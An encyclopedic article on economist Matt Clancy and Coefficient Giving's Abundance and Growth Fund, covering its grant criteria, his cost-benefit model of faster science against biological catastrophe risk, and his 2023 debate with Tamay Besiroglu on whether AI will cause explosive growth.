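# Matt Clancy and the innovation and growth grantmaking of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving)

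## Who Matt Clancy is and what his program funds

Matt Clancy is an economist of innovation who directs the Abundance and Growth Fund, a $120 million fund that makes grants to speed up science, technology and economic growth, mainly in the United States. The fund is part of Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco funder and adviser to donors that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving says it has directed more than $4 billion in grants, mostly to other causes, including global health, farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and the risks of advanced AI. Clancy has written a long report on whether faster science does more good than harm, and in 2023 he debated Tamay Besiroglu, who studies trends in AI, on whether AI will bring explosive economic growth.

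### Career

Clancy has a PhD in economics from Iowa State University, where he also taught. According to his Coefficient Giving staff biography, *Matt Clancy*, before joining the funder he also worked on science policy at the US Department of Agriculture and was employed by the Institute for Progress, a bipartisan Washington think tank that argues for reforms to speed up innovation.

Clancy became known for his website *New Things Under the Sun*, which he calls a living literature review, meaning a collection of plain-language articles on academic research that the writer updates as new studies appear. It covers social science research on innovation, such as how public research money affects productivity, and had more than 18,000 subscribers by May 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the New Leader of Our Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025). In a lecture that Gerard (2026) published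 as *Matt Clancy on Science and the Returns to R&D*, Clancy described "a weird career" in which the review became well known and then he got a job in philanthropy. Research is no longer his main work, though he recently co-wrote a paper in *Science* on what would have happened if the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, had been 40% smaller.

Clancy worked at the Institute for Progress before he joined Open Philanthropy, which was one of the institute's founding donors. He was still a senior fellow at the institute in May 2025.

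### Why a philanthropist would pay for growth

Any number of people can use an idea at the same time, whereas only one farmer can drive a tractor. Once one hospital has learned to treat infections with penicillin, every other hospital can do the same, and the first loses nothing. Economists therefore call ideas non-rival. An inventor can sell a new drug or machine but cannot charge for most of the benefit that follows, because rivals copy the idea, patents run out and later inventors build on it for free. As a result, private firms do less research than would be best for everyone.

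Alexander Berger, the funder's chief executive, and his colleague Otis Reid base their case for the fund on this argument in *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund* (2025). They cite the Stanford economist Chad Jones, who attributes about half of the growth in US income per person over the past 50 years to growth in ideas, and Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers, who estimate that each dollar spent on research and development (R&D) returns $14.40 to society. Clancy and his colleague Tom Davidson estimated even larger returns when they counted benefits abroad. Small differences in the pace of progress also compound, and *28 Thoughts on Abundance and Growth*, published by the fund, gives the example that income rises by about 65% over 50 years if it grows at 1% a year, and by about 170% if it grows at 2%. Clancy published his own rough calculation, *A little progress is worth a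 trillion dollars*, on the fund's blog in 2026.

Governments already pay for research for these reasons, on a scale no donor can match. The US government spends roughly 0.6% of GDP on scientific and technological R&D, well over $150 billion a year. The fund has about $40 million a year, and adding that to the research budget would change very little. It therefore supports metascience, the study of how science is funded and organized and how to make it work better, because a slightly better way of choosing proposals would apply to the whole public budget. Its staff describe a system for choosing research proposals as a "social technology", which turns time and money into results and can be tested and redesigned like any other technology.

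Gerard adds that elected governments may neglect slower kinds of research because the politicians who vote for it leave office long before it has its greatest effect. Technology development brings benefits almost at once, but basic research takes about 20 years to have its greatest effect. Donors can wait that long because they don't have to win elections.

None of this shows that a particular grant will do much good. A high return on research spending applies to a metascience grant only if the grant changes how someone else spends research money, and that change is much harder to measure than the return itself. The fund's staff partly concede this in their list of 28 thoughts, where they write that the desirability of growth does not offer much guidance on what to do.

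### From program to fund

Open Philanthropy began making innovation grants in 2021, before it had a program for them. Clancy joined in November 2022 as the first head of its Innovation Policy program. In a 2024 job advertisement for a program associate, Open Philanthropy described the program's aim as driving growth "without unduly increasing risks from emerging technologies". The program funded experiments in how to run science, early-stage technologies that might speed up research, work on skilled migration, living literature reviews, and efforts to identify and reduce catastrophic risks.

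In March 2025 the funder combined this work and its older housing grants in the new Abundance and Growth Fund, which was to spend at least $120 million over three years. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, committed $60 million, and other private donors matched it. The only one of these donors Berger and Reid name is Patrick Collison, who helped launch the progress studies movement, a loose community that studies what drives human progress and how to get more of it. Open Philanthropy had already given almost $27 million for housing reform since 2015 and over $20 million for innovation since 2021. Berger and Reid said the fund would nearly triple Open Philanthropy's earlier commitments.

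Berger and Reid said the timing was political. Democrats and Republicans were both showing interest in cutting the rules that slow building and research, and Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson were about to publish *Abundance*, a book arguing for such cuts. They also warned that political moods can shift quickly. They thought three years was long enough to see early signs of progress and short enough to change course.

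Clancy ran the fund on an interim basis while Open Philanthropy advertised for a permanent head. Open Philanthropy gave him the job on May 30, 2025, after what it called a competitive process. In his statement that day, he said the fund's remit was wider because new ideas don't help people until someone turns them into goods and services they can use, and many barriers stand in the way. The grants now go beyond science to housing, energy, clinical trials and state capacity, which is the government's general ability to get things done.

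Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving that November. Klemin (2025) reported in the *Coefficient Giving Newsletter* that the fund's team had more than doubled by then. Alex Armlovich joined from the Niskanen Center, a think tank, to lead housing; Willow Latham-Proença joined from the Congressional Budget Office to lead energy; and Dylan Matthews joined from the news site Vox to lead state capacity and new areas. Jordan Dworkin, a biostatistician, leads the innovation policy portfolio that Clancy used to run. In early 2026, the team still gave the fund's size as $120 million in its introduction on Coefficient Giving's site.

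### What the grants buy

Most of the individual grants are modest. Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to Speculative Technologies for its Brains program, which trains people to lead ambitious, coordinated research programs. It gave the University of Pennsylvania $1.1 million over two years to model high-skilled immigration through the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which estimates how policies affect the economy and the federal budget. A lawmaker weighing a visa bill will want to know its cost, and a model that leaves out what immigrant scientists and engineers add to growth will make the bill look worse than it is. Two smaller gifts, of $20,000 and $11,000, went to the economist Heidi Williams at Dartmouth to cover travel to workshops on estimating the effects of public policies.

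Two of the fund's grants date from its first months. In May 2025, it gave Convergent Research $1.1 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki, an online database that reproduces the funder's grant descriptions. Convergent Research sets up focused research organizations, which pursue a defined technical milestone and share what they produce with other scientists. In June 2025, the fund gave $238,460 to the Good Science Project so that Jeremy Berg could expand a public dashboard that tracks how the NIH distributes its grants, according to Longterm Wiki's *Good Science Project* page.

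Most of this money goes to training, forecasts, data and organizations, and very little buys laboratory equipment. The funder hopes that these grants will influence how others spend much larger sums. In the successes it cites, grantees also worked to influence larger institutions. The Institute for Progress began working with the National Science Foundation in 2023 on new ways to fund high-risk research. Open New York, a housing group, helped pass the City of Yes, which the city's planning department expects to add 80,000 homes over 15 years. Berger and Reid say that their grantees "contributed" to such wins, but do not estimate how much would have happened without them.

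Clancy is funding others to write living literature reviews, as he did. A grant covers a quarter to a third of a writer's time, according to *Abundance and Growth Fund Living Literature Review Grant*. The fund prefers writers with a PhD or similar expertise, and neglected topics that matter to policymakers. Coefficient Giving was still inviting proposals in August 2026.

### The Pop-Up Journal

Economists disagree about how much society gets back from public spending on research, the question that matters most to the fund, and a literature review cannot make them agree. Estimates run from about $2 of benefit per dollar to $10 or more, according to the Sloan Foundation's *Call for Letters of Inquiry*. Clancy said in a lecture that economists will say the return is high but can't get much more specific. Yet a government choosing a research budget would need to know the return on the next dollar,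 the return on other uses of the money and the economic cost of raising it in taxes.

The Pop-Up Journal, which will run for a fixed five years and address a single question, is an attempt to narrow the range. The question is named after Zvi Griliches, the economist who began working on it in the 1950s. Dalmeet Singh Chawla reports in *Pop-up journals for policy research* that Coefficient Giving and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a New York grantmaker, have put about $1 million into the initiative. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of academic economists, hosts it, and Craig Garthwaite of Northwestern University and Tim Simcoe of Boston University direct it.

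Clancy argues for five years because journals usually announce a special issue about a year ahead, so only people already working on the topic can contribute. Five years gives researchers time to think of a study, start it and finish it. The Pop-Up Journal Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes at most one issue a year, containing five to ten papers, replications or datasets, plus a readable essay on the state of knowledge. A steering committee of scholars and officials is to give its best guesses at the answer, with confidence intervals, and revise them as evidence comes in.

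The journal is still mostly in preparation and has not yet published the agreed estimate it is meant to supply. A workshop in February 2026 led to a list of open questions, which appeared as the Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda*. The funders then invited proposals for new studies, at about $250,000 each, with a deadline of April 30. The NBER has posted a list of classic studies and scheduled a meeting in Washington for October 2, 2026, to present new work and inaugurate the journal, as announced in NBER's *The Rate of Return to R&D Investments*. The first issue seems to be due in 2027, the date given on an unfinished demonstration site, *2027: The inaugural issue*, where the main review essay was still "to be commissioned".

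The strongest new evidence has come from outside the program. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2026) examined every significant change in research appropriations at five large federal agencies since the Second World War and traced how innovation and productivity changed afterwards. From this they estimated an elasticity, the percentage by which business output rises when the stock of nondefense government R&D grows by 1%. The return is this elasticity multiplied by business output and divided by the R&D stock. Because the stock is small relative to output, even a low elasticity implies a large return, in this case 140 to 210 percent. They credit government-funded R&D with a fifth of the growth in business-sector productivity since the war and conclude that the federal government spends far too little on nondefense research.

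These percentages are annual returns, while the dollar figures are the total present value of a dollar of research. Gerard quotes Jones and Summers for a social return of about 67% a year. If a dollar of research yields 67 cents every year forever, those returns are worth $13.40 today at a 5% annual discount rate, close to the $14.40 that Berger and Reid cite from the same economists. A different discount rate would change the dollar figure considerably, and such choices may explain some of the disagreement in the literature.

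The spread can affect whether a grant meets the fund's threshold. If a grant that only shifts public money into research scores 2,000 on the fund's scale when a research dollar yields $10, it scores 400 when a research dollar yields $2. The threshold lies between those scores.

### How the fund judges a grant

Coefficient Giving's global health and wellbeing work, which includes the growth fund, compares grants across causes on one scale of human welfare. Armlovich explains the method in *Housing reforms we want to help fund* (2026). It assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so the same percentage raise does everyone the same amount of good. A dollar for someone who consumes $10,000 a year therefore counts ten times as much as a dollar for someone who consumes $100,000.

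The unit is the CG$, the benefit of giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Under the logarithmic rule, a dollar given to someone with income *y* is worth 50,000/*y* CG$, which is 100 for someone earning $500, 5 for someone earning $10,000, and 0.5 for someone earning $100,000. A grant's social return on investment (SROI) is the welfare gain credited to it, in CG$, divided by its size in dollars.

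A grant has to reach a social return on investment (SROI) of roughly 1,000. Handing out cash would fall far short, since a dollar is worth 1,000 units only to someone living on $50 a year. A grant can reach that level by saving lives very cheaply, or by changing a rule or a budget that affects many more people than the grant could pay to help directly.

The bar is this high because of what else the money could do. Armlovich gives the example of HIV treatment interrupted by cuts in foreign aid. Other uses include programs recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to which Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have committed $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028 (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The growth fund's $120 million, also for three years, is less than 3% of that. Armlovich admits that it can feel silly to reject a proposal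 because it does only 500 times as much good as it costs. The fund may pass such proposals on to donors who give only within the United States.

The fund's method shares most of its steps with the US government's cost-benefit analyses: describing what would happen without the policy, estimating gains and losses over time, allowing for uncertainty, and testing which assumptions most affect the result. But a federal analysis compares a policy's total benefits with its total costs, whereas the fund divides the gain it can attribute to its grant by the size of that grant alone. A ratio of 1,000 therefore means that the attributed gain is 1,000 times the grant, not that the policy returns 1,000 times what society spends on it.

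### The housing example

The fund has published its working numbers for housing. Armlovich's team uses each additional home in a high-demand city as a proxy for the resulting welfare gains, an idea borrowed from clinical trials, where doctors may track blood pressure instead of heart attacks. The team researches the value of a home in depth once, then reuses the result for every grant. The current model covers six metropolitan areas: San Francisco, Los Angeles, Seattle, New York, Boston and Washington.

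Under the model, a grant in those areas can spend up to about $470 per extra home, so a $1 million grant must lead to roughly 2,100 extra homes (1,000,000/470). Each dollar has to buy 1,000 units of welfare, which means each home must be worth about CG$470,000. Some of that value is the gap between what homes sell for and what it costs to supply them, which is wide in these cities. Some also comes from people reaching better jobs and from the new ideas that productive cities generate and that spread abroad. Because the unit is tied to an income of $50,000, gains to richer people count for less. If all the benefit of a home went to people earning $100,000, it would take $940,000 of gains to make up CG$470,000.

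The 2,100 homes must be ones that the grant itself brought about, after the team has allowed for uncertainty, what would have happened anyway, and the work of other advocates and funders. If New York's planning department is right that the City of Yes reform will produce 80,000 homes, 2,100 is about 2.7% of them. Ignoring the years before many of the homes are built, a $1 million grant would just meet the bar if the chance of such a reform rose by 2.7 percentage points and the grant was responsible for the whole increase. If it was responsible for only half, the chance would have to rise by 5.3 points.

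Nobody can measure a change of that size in the odds of a single vote, which leaves the estimate open to the charge of false precision. The $470 figure rests on judgments about city politics, who deserves credit and the worth of a home, any of which could be off by a factor of two. If a home is worth half the value used in the model, the fund should pay only $235 for it, and the same $1 million must produce about 4,300 homes.

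Armlovich's brief reply to people who distrust overconfident experts on housing is that no expert can settle the personal question of how and where to live. That fairly answers the fear that planners will decide for everyone, but it barely addresses the error in the estimates. The working practices he describes are a better defense. The team tests which assumptions matter most, and applicants don't need their own economic model. The 2024 job advertisement was similarly modest in its call for people who could ground their numbers in the best evidence available, "even if imperfect".

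The imprecision matters more in some comparisons than in others. An error in the value of a home affects the scores of two housing grants in the same city equally, so the method can rank them even if the $470 is wrong. The error does not cancel when a housing grant is compared with HIV treatment, so in that case a grant that scores 900 is not reliably worse than one that scores 1,100. The bar of 1,000 is most useful for rejecting proposals that miss it by a factor of ten. For proposals close to the bar, the grantmaker still has to decide by judging the people and the politics.

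## Clancy's report on whether faster science does more good than harm

Economists of innovation usually assume that faster science is good for people, and Clancy used to be frustrated when anyone doubted it. He later decided that it was a mistake to take this for granted. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) estimates how dangerous new biology would have to be before speeding up science did more harm than good. Clancy first published the report in December 2023 and revised it in May 2024, with a disclaimer that his views were not necessarily Open Philanthropy's.

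He explains the dilemma with an example in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Matt Clancy on whether science is good*. Suppose grants like his make science 10% faster, so the world is a year ahead after ten years. Suppose also that a cheap form of genetic engineering, which terrorists could use to cause pandemics, would otherwise arrive in year ten. The grants bring it forward to year nine, and everyone lives through an extra year of danger. If advanced AI arrives in year ten and can defend against such attacks, the grants have created a danger the world would otherwise have escaped.

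A funder cannot easily avoid the problem by backing only safe research, because a better way of choosing proposals speeds up both good and bad discoveries. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related for anyone to keep them apart for long. Clancy replies that separating them for even a few years could be valuable if AI is about to transform the world. His report covers only biological dangers, partly because most advances in AI come from companies, outside the academic system that his grants affect.

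### How the model works

Clancy compares a world in which science carries on as usual with one in which all science stops for a year and then resumes. The difference in total welfare is the value of a year of science. In each year of healthy life, a person's welfare is

u = 2 + ln(y/y₀),

where y is income in that year and y₀ is income today. Someone who has died gets zero. A 1% raise adds about 0.01, so a healthy year at today's income counts as much as giving 200 people a 1% raise for a year. The funder uses the same exchange rate, although the studies it draws on value a healthy year at anything from six months' to ten years' income, according to Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness*.

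Clancy assumes that technological progress raises incomes by 1% a year and that a year without science would reduce this to 0.75%. About 24% of patents cite a scientific article, and because such patents tend to be more valuable, he credits them with 30% of the value of progress. He guesses that stopping science for a year would halve progress on these inventions and slow it by a fifth on inventions that depend on science indirectly, which account for another 50% of the value. The total loss is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 25%. A lost year of science therefore leaves everyone about 0.25% poorer in every later year, a loss worth CG$125 per person per year.

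For health, Clancy starts from world life expectancy, which was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about a third of a year annually. He attributes 56% of the rise to science, most of it directly and the rest through economic growth. On that assumption, a year of science adds about ten weeks to the average life.

These benefits arrive late. Clancy allows 20 years for a discovery to become a useful technology in rich countries and another 54 for it to reach the average person in the world. He bases the 54 years on how far world income and life expectancy lag behind those of the United States, Britain and Germany. A pandemic, by contrast, can cross the world in weeks. He assumes that the "time of perils", when advances in biology raise the yearly risk of a man-made catastrophe, begins after only 15 years, around 2038.

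Clancy gives future people the same moral weight as people alive now, but he discounts the future because he doubts that anyone can predict it. He assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends stop being a guide. Transformative AI accounts for 1.6 percentage points of this, and other disasters and breaks in economic history account for the rest. Past trends then have a 74% chance of still holding when the dangers begin in 15 years, but only a 22% chance when the benefits arrive in 74 years. This assumption makes it harder to show that faster science does more good than harm, as Clancy intended.

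Clancy uses a family to illustrate the trade-off. A parent can delay the time of perils by a year, but only by giving up a year of science. Let *d* be the extra yearly chance of death during the time of perils, and *U* the value of a lifetime. The expected loss from an extra year of danger is 2*dU*, because if the child dies, the grandchild is never born. Only the grandchild lives late enough to benefit from the science, which improves that life by 0.125% through income and 0.261% through health. The parent should choose science if 2*d* is less than the total of 0.386%, so *d* must be below about 0.19%. Clancy thinks the true break-even value of *d* is probably between 0.1% and 0.4%.

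### A return of about 70

If there is no time of perils, the simplest version of the full model gives a return of 331, meaning that an average dollar spent on science does as much good as giving $331 to people who earn $50,000 a year. Most of that return comes from an unrealistic treatment of health, in which losing a year of science slows population growth forever. So Clancy built a second version with a fixed number of births each year and health gains that shrink as people approach a maximum age of 120. The return falls to 69, and a little over half of it comes from higher incomes. He prefers this version and puts its return at roughly 70 in his summary and around 60 in his closing discussion.

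In the interview, Clancy checked the result against his own life. Forty years of progress at 1% a year should have made his life 20% to 30% better. He found the figure believable after listing remote work, podcasts, online shopping and friends whom modern medicine had saved. The exercise supports his way of valuing income, but it cannot test his guess that a quarter of progress depends on science.

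A return of 70 is still far below the funder's threshold. In July 2026 the funder lowered its bar for global health and wellbeing grants from about 2,000 to about 1,000 (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). To meet the new bar, each dollar the fund gives must do as much good as about 14 dollars of average science spending (1,000 / 70), compared with about 29 under the old bar. The ratio is approximate because the 70 and the 1,000 come from different years and may rest on different assumptions.

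A grant that improves a large research budget could still meet the bar. A $1 million grant has to do as much good as about $14 million of science spending, which is about 0.01% of what the US government spends on research in a year. If government research is about as valuable as the average in Clancy's model, the grant would only need to make one year of that research 0.01% more productive.

The 14 is unrelated to the $14.40 that Jones and Summers estimate for each dollar of R&D. Clancy's 70 is also on a different scale, because it includes benefits worldwide and gives more weight to dollars that go to poorer people. Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that Jones and Summers's estimate covers government and private research together, so it cannot show whether government research does better or worse than the average. His own figure has a similar weakness,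 because it measures the return on an average dollar of science rather than the next one.

Governments paid for research without waiting for economists to agree on the return. In the 2026 lecture that Gerard published, Clancy said that science proved its worth to the US government in the Second World War, through radar, wartime medicine and the atomic bomb. He also uses nuclear weapons as his example of why science need not always be good for humanity.

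### The forecasts

To quantify the danger, Clancy used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The organizers released its results with the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. About half of the roughly 170 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record in short-term forecasting tournaments. The others were experts on threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

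Participants first made forecasts alone. Experts then discussed theirs with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters. Next, the organizers merged expert groups with superforecaster groups so that the two could argue. Finally, everyone saw what other groups had written and could revise their forecasts once more. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. Since nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, they also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

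Superforecasters gave a median chance of 4% that, by 2100, a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The median among experts was 10.25%. For other pathogens, the medians were 3.62% and 8.14%. Both groups thought the yearly risk from engineered pathogens would be higher between 2030 and 2050 than before 2030, which fits the idea of a time of perils. Clancy calls this weak evidence, because the forecasts varied widely and only 14 of the experts specialized in biosecurity.

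His model requires an individual's extra chance of dying each year, which the tournament's questions did not cover, so he worked it out from several other answers. He allowed for the possibility that AI would transform the world before a pandemic happened, and used a follow-up survey on how deadly the pandemics might be. He also assumed that pandemics killing 1% to 10% of people would kill 2% on average, and that larger ones short of human extinction would kill 20%.

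The superforecasters' answers imply an extra 0.0021% chance of dying each year, equivalent to one more year like 2021, at the height of covid, every 48 years. The experts' answers imply 0.0385%, or one such year every two and a half years. The implied yearly chance of extinction is about 1 in 625,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 4,375 for the experts. The experts' figures are roughly 20 times higher for deaths and 140 times higher for extinction, but their median for a pandemic by 2100 was only two and a half times higher. The first two gaps are larger because the experts expected a steeper rise in risk and thought extinction far more likely.

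| Forecast used | Extra yearly chance of death | Return, simple model | Return, realistic health |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 0% | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |
| Break-even | 0.1545% (simple), 0.1315% (realistic) | 0 | 0 |

If deaths are the only harm, science does much more good than harm under either group's forecasts. Even the experts' figure is less than a third of the break-even level of about 0.15%, which is equivalent to losing half of humanity once every 320 years. If the time of perils began next year, the return in the simple model under the experts' forecasts would fall only slightly, from 239 to 227.

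### Why extinction changes the answer

These results leave out what humanity would lose if a pandemic ended civilization. If a pandemic kills even a very large number of people but humanity survives, later generations still benefit from the science. Extinction would also destroy everything that would have come afterwards, so how much harm it does depends on how much the future is worth.

Clancy measures that value in years of present world welfare. In the realistic health model, his break-even figures imply that a year of science is worth about 8 days of present world welfare on the experts' forecasts and 11 days on the superforecasters'. That year of science also adds a year of extinction risk. On the experts' forecasts, the added risk is a 1 in 4,375 chance of losing the future, which is worth accepting for 8 days of welfare only if the future is worth less than 4,375 × 8 days, or about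 95 years. On the superforecasters' forecasts, the risk is 1 in 625,000, so the limit is 625,000 × 11 days, or about 19,000 years. In the simple model, the limits are 472 and about 91,000 years.

Many people would say that humanity probably has more than a century of good life ahead, and if they also trust the experts, they should not want faster science. Someone who trusts the superforecasters can value the future very highly and still favor faster science. Suppose that the population stays constant, incomes grow by 1% a year, and future welfare counts for 0.2% less with each passing year, the rate Davidson used in his study of research. The future is then worth about 1,750 years of present welfare, which is far above the experts' limit and far below the superforecasters'. Between those limits, the answer depends entirely on which forecasters to believe. For someone who thinks humanity might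 settle the galaxy, faster science is not worthwhile on either forecast, because even a tiny chance of so vast a future would outweigh the benefits.

Better science might also reduce the danger, but Clancy found that it would help less than he expected. To offset bringing the time of perils forward by a year, a program would have to permanently cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2%. A year of ordinary science reduces the overall risk of death by only about 0.26%.

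He is more hopeful that science would respond to a crisis. After May 2020, roughly one in 20 new scientific papers were about covid, and US research funding shifted quickly in response to AIDS and bioterrorism. If faster science also ended the time of perils sooner, people might not spend any more time in danger. He concedes that a problem can take a long time to solve even when scientists turn to it quickly. AIDS took many years to bring under control, and the covid vaccines relied on decades of earlier work.

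### Which forecasters to believe

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, partly because the people who best predicted other participants' answers tended to think extinction less likely. The fifth of superforecasters who were best at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy takes skill at predicting others' answers as a sign that someone understands the other side's arguments. It may also reflect how typical a person's own views are. People often assume that others think as they do, so someone with an unusually high forecast will predict the others badly even if that forecast is right.

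He also suspects that the experts are pessimistic in general. The third of participants most worried about AI put the chance that a natural disaster such as an asteroid strike would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. Worries about AI should have little bearing on asteroids. Clancy thinks pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe, whereas superforecasters soon find out whether they were right and learn from their mistakes. But that feedback is mostly about ordinary events over short periods, so it may teach them little about disasters that have never happened.

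The experts' track record is his weakest evidence. In a 2014 report by Gary Ackerman, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances that various groups would carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates add up to 2.75 expected attacks, and their lowest to 1.23. Only one seems to have happened. But if attacks are independent and the true average was 2.75, there would still be one attack or none about a quarter of the time.

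The tournament's organizers are more cautious than Clancy about siding with either the superforecasters or the experts. Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that nobody knows how to get reliable forecasts of very unlikely events. He thought the superforecasters might know too little about the subject, or the experts might exaggerate the risks.

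By September 2025 the organizers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the results give little support to either side. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong ...*. The organizers also found no significant link between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur.

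Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI. Across four measures of progress, they had given what happened an average chance of 9.7%, while experts had given it 24.6%. They gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. This matters for Clancy's argument because he expects AI to make biological weapons easier to develop. Forecasters who underestimated AI may have underestimated that danger too, although four questions are too few to be sure.

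### Clancy's own odds

Clancy wrote his conclusions before these results came out. He put the chance that the superforecasters were right at about 75%. If the experts were right, he saw a 50% chance that the world already had the scientific knowledge behind the danger, in which case slowing science would not delay the danger. If the world did not yet have that knowledge, he saw a 50% chance that faster science would reduce the risk of extinction overall. Multiplying 25% by 50% and again by 50% gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the risk. He called this level of precision "a bit of a fiction".

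A 6% chance of being wrong may still be too high if being wrong could mean extinction. Clancy acknowledges this but declines to weigh the 6% by what humanity could lose, because he distrusts models that depart so far from historical experience. Using his numbers, a 6.25% chance of facing the experts' extinction risk of 1 in 4,375 gives a risk of roughly 1 in 70,000. If a year of science is worth 11 days of world welfare, faster science is worth that risk only if the future is worth less than about 2,100 years of world welfare, uncomfortably close to the 1,750 years that a 0.2% discount rate gives. This counts only the cases in which faster science raises the risk. Clancy thinks it equally likely that faster science would lower the risk if the experts are right and it is not too late, which could cancel the harm, but he does not estimate by how much.

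Clancy concludes that funders should usually treat speeding up science and reducing catastrophic risks as separate goals. Someone judging a grant to improve peer review can normally ignore its effect on pandemics, while other grants go directly towards preventing them. He makes an exception for research with unusually obvious dangers. The approach depends on somebody paying for the safety work, since a funder that only sped up science would bring the dangers forward without reducing them. Clancy still strongly supports faster progress, and in *Five Reasons to Study the Economics of Innovation* (2026) he calls technological progress the best way to improve human lives in the long run.

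## The 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu on AI and explosive growth

In the spring of 2023, Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu spent several months debating in a shared document what would happen to the economy if AI could do most or all of the work people do. Besiroglu was then a research scientist at MIT and associate director of Epoch, a group that tracks trends in AI. The magazine *Asterisk* published the exchange that June as *The Great Inflection?* (2023), with a note that the opinions were not necessarily those of their employers.

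The debate concerned AI far more capable than the chatbots of the time, able to run companies, design and carry out experiments, and direct films. Besiroglu thought it about 80% likely that someone would develop such AI this century. Taking its development as given, he and Clancy debated whether growth would then become explosive, meaning at least ten times the past century's yearly rate for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65%. Clancy put it at 10% to 20%, with most of that probability on the lowest growth rates that would qualify, although he expected AI to speed growth up.

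Income per person grew by about 2% a year over the twentieth century. At 20% a year it would rise sixfold in a decade, an increase that takes about 90 years at 2%. Clancy pointed out that 90 years was long enough to get from covered wagons to rockets.

Besiroglu's two figures together imply a 52% chance of explosive growth this century (0.80 × 0.65). That fits the "about even" odds in a longer paper that Open Philanthropy helped fund, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023).

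### Why AI might be different

Clancy said that electricity, industrial chemistry and computers each transformed daily life, yet US growth stayed close to 2% a year throughout. He asked what would make AI different. Besiroglu answered that none of those inventions could fully replace human workers, including those who come up with new ideas.

A company that builds a second factory and staffs it with as many workers as the first should get twice the output. If the whole economy doubles its workers and equipment, it also has twice the resources for research, and every factory can use the resulting ideas at once. Output therefore more than doubles. Besiroglu argued that for most of history this produced a loop in which more people had more ideas, and the extra output supported a still larger population. The loop weakened in the twentieth century because biology limits how fast a population can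 grow. AI could restore it, since a company can buy more AI workers just as it buys machines.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, once AI can do all the work, output is

Y = A × K^β,

where K is the stock of machines, including AI workers, A is the level of technology, and β measures how much output rises when machines multiply. Ideas get harder to find, so doubling research spending does not double A. They use an estimate from US data that implies a rise of about 25%, or a factor of 2^0.32. If doubling the machines doubles output (β = 1), then doubling machines and research together multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. The economy can reinvest the gain and grow faster still. Growth keeps accelerating as long as β is above 0.68, which means that doubling the machines has to raise output by only about 60%.

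They also argue that growth could be explosive without any new ideas. They estimate that about $15,000 of hardware could perform as many calculations as a human brain. At that price, an economy that saved 20% of its income could add AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. They assume software as efficient as the brain, but nobody had such software in 2023.

Clancy agreed that this was a fair account of what the growth models imply, and said it was one reason he didn't think explosive growth was impossible. But he doubted that AI would replace people completely or quickly enough for the models to apply.

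### Why a century of automation left growth at 2%

Clancy based his reply on a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones. Inventing something takes many tasks, from forming a theory to working out how to manufacture the product, and all of them have to be done. If machines take over half the tasks and finish them instantly, people still need as long as before for the other half, so progress is no faster. Progress speeds up only if the displaced workers retrain for the remaining tasks, each of which then has twice as many workers and takes half the time.

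Suppose that machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, and that invention gets harder, so each task needs 1% more hours every year. With 1,000 workers on 1,000 tasks, automating ten tasks leaves about 1% more labor for each of the other 990. That just covers the extra hours, so growth stays at 2%. Clancy thought this matched the twentieth century, when machines took over a great deal of work and growth did not accelerate.

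Much faster automation would break the pattern, but making progress ten times as fast would require machines to do at least 90% of the tasks, because only then would each remaining task have ten times as many workers. Automating every task would also break it, because no human tasks would remain to slow the rest and a richer economy could immediately do more research.

Besiroglu thought this underestimated machines. He said that even if AI did only 75% of the tasks in the economy, the extra output from those tasks would be worth a lot. It might take ten times as many AI workers to match the effect of doubling all human inputs, but chipmakers could supply them. He thought output could rise tenfold to a hundredfold once people also moved to the remaining tasks.

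A formula that two Stanford economists published later, in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), makes it possible to check this. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily plenty of one task's output can make up for a shortage of another's. At zero, tasks are like left and right shoes. At one or above, no task is essential. If machines become unlimited at tasks that account for a share *s* of costs, output is multiplied by

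(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

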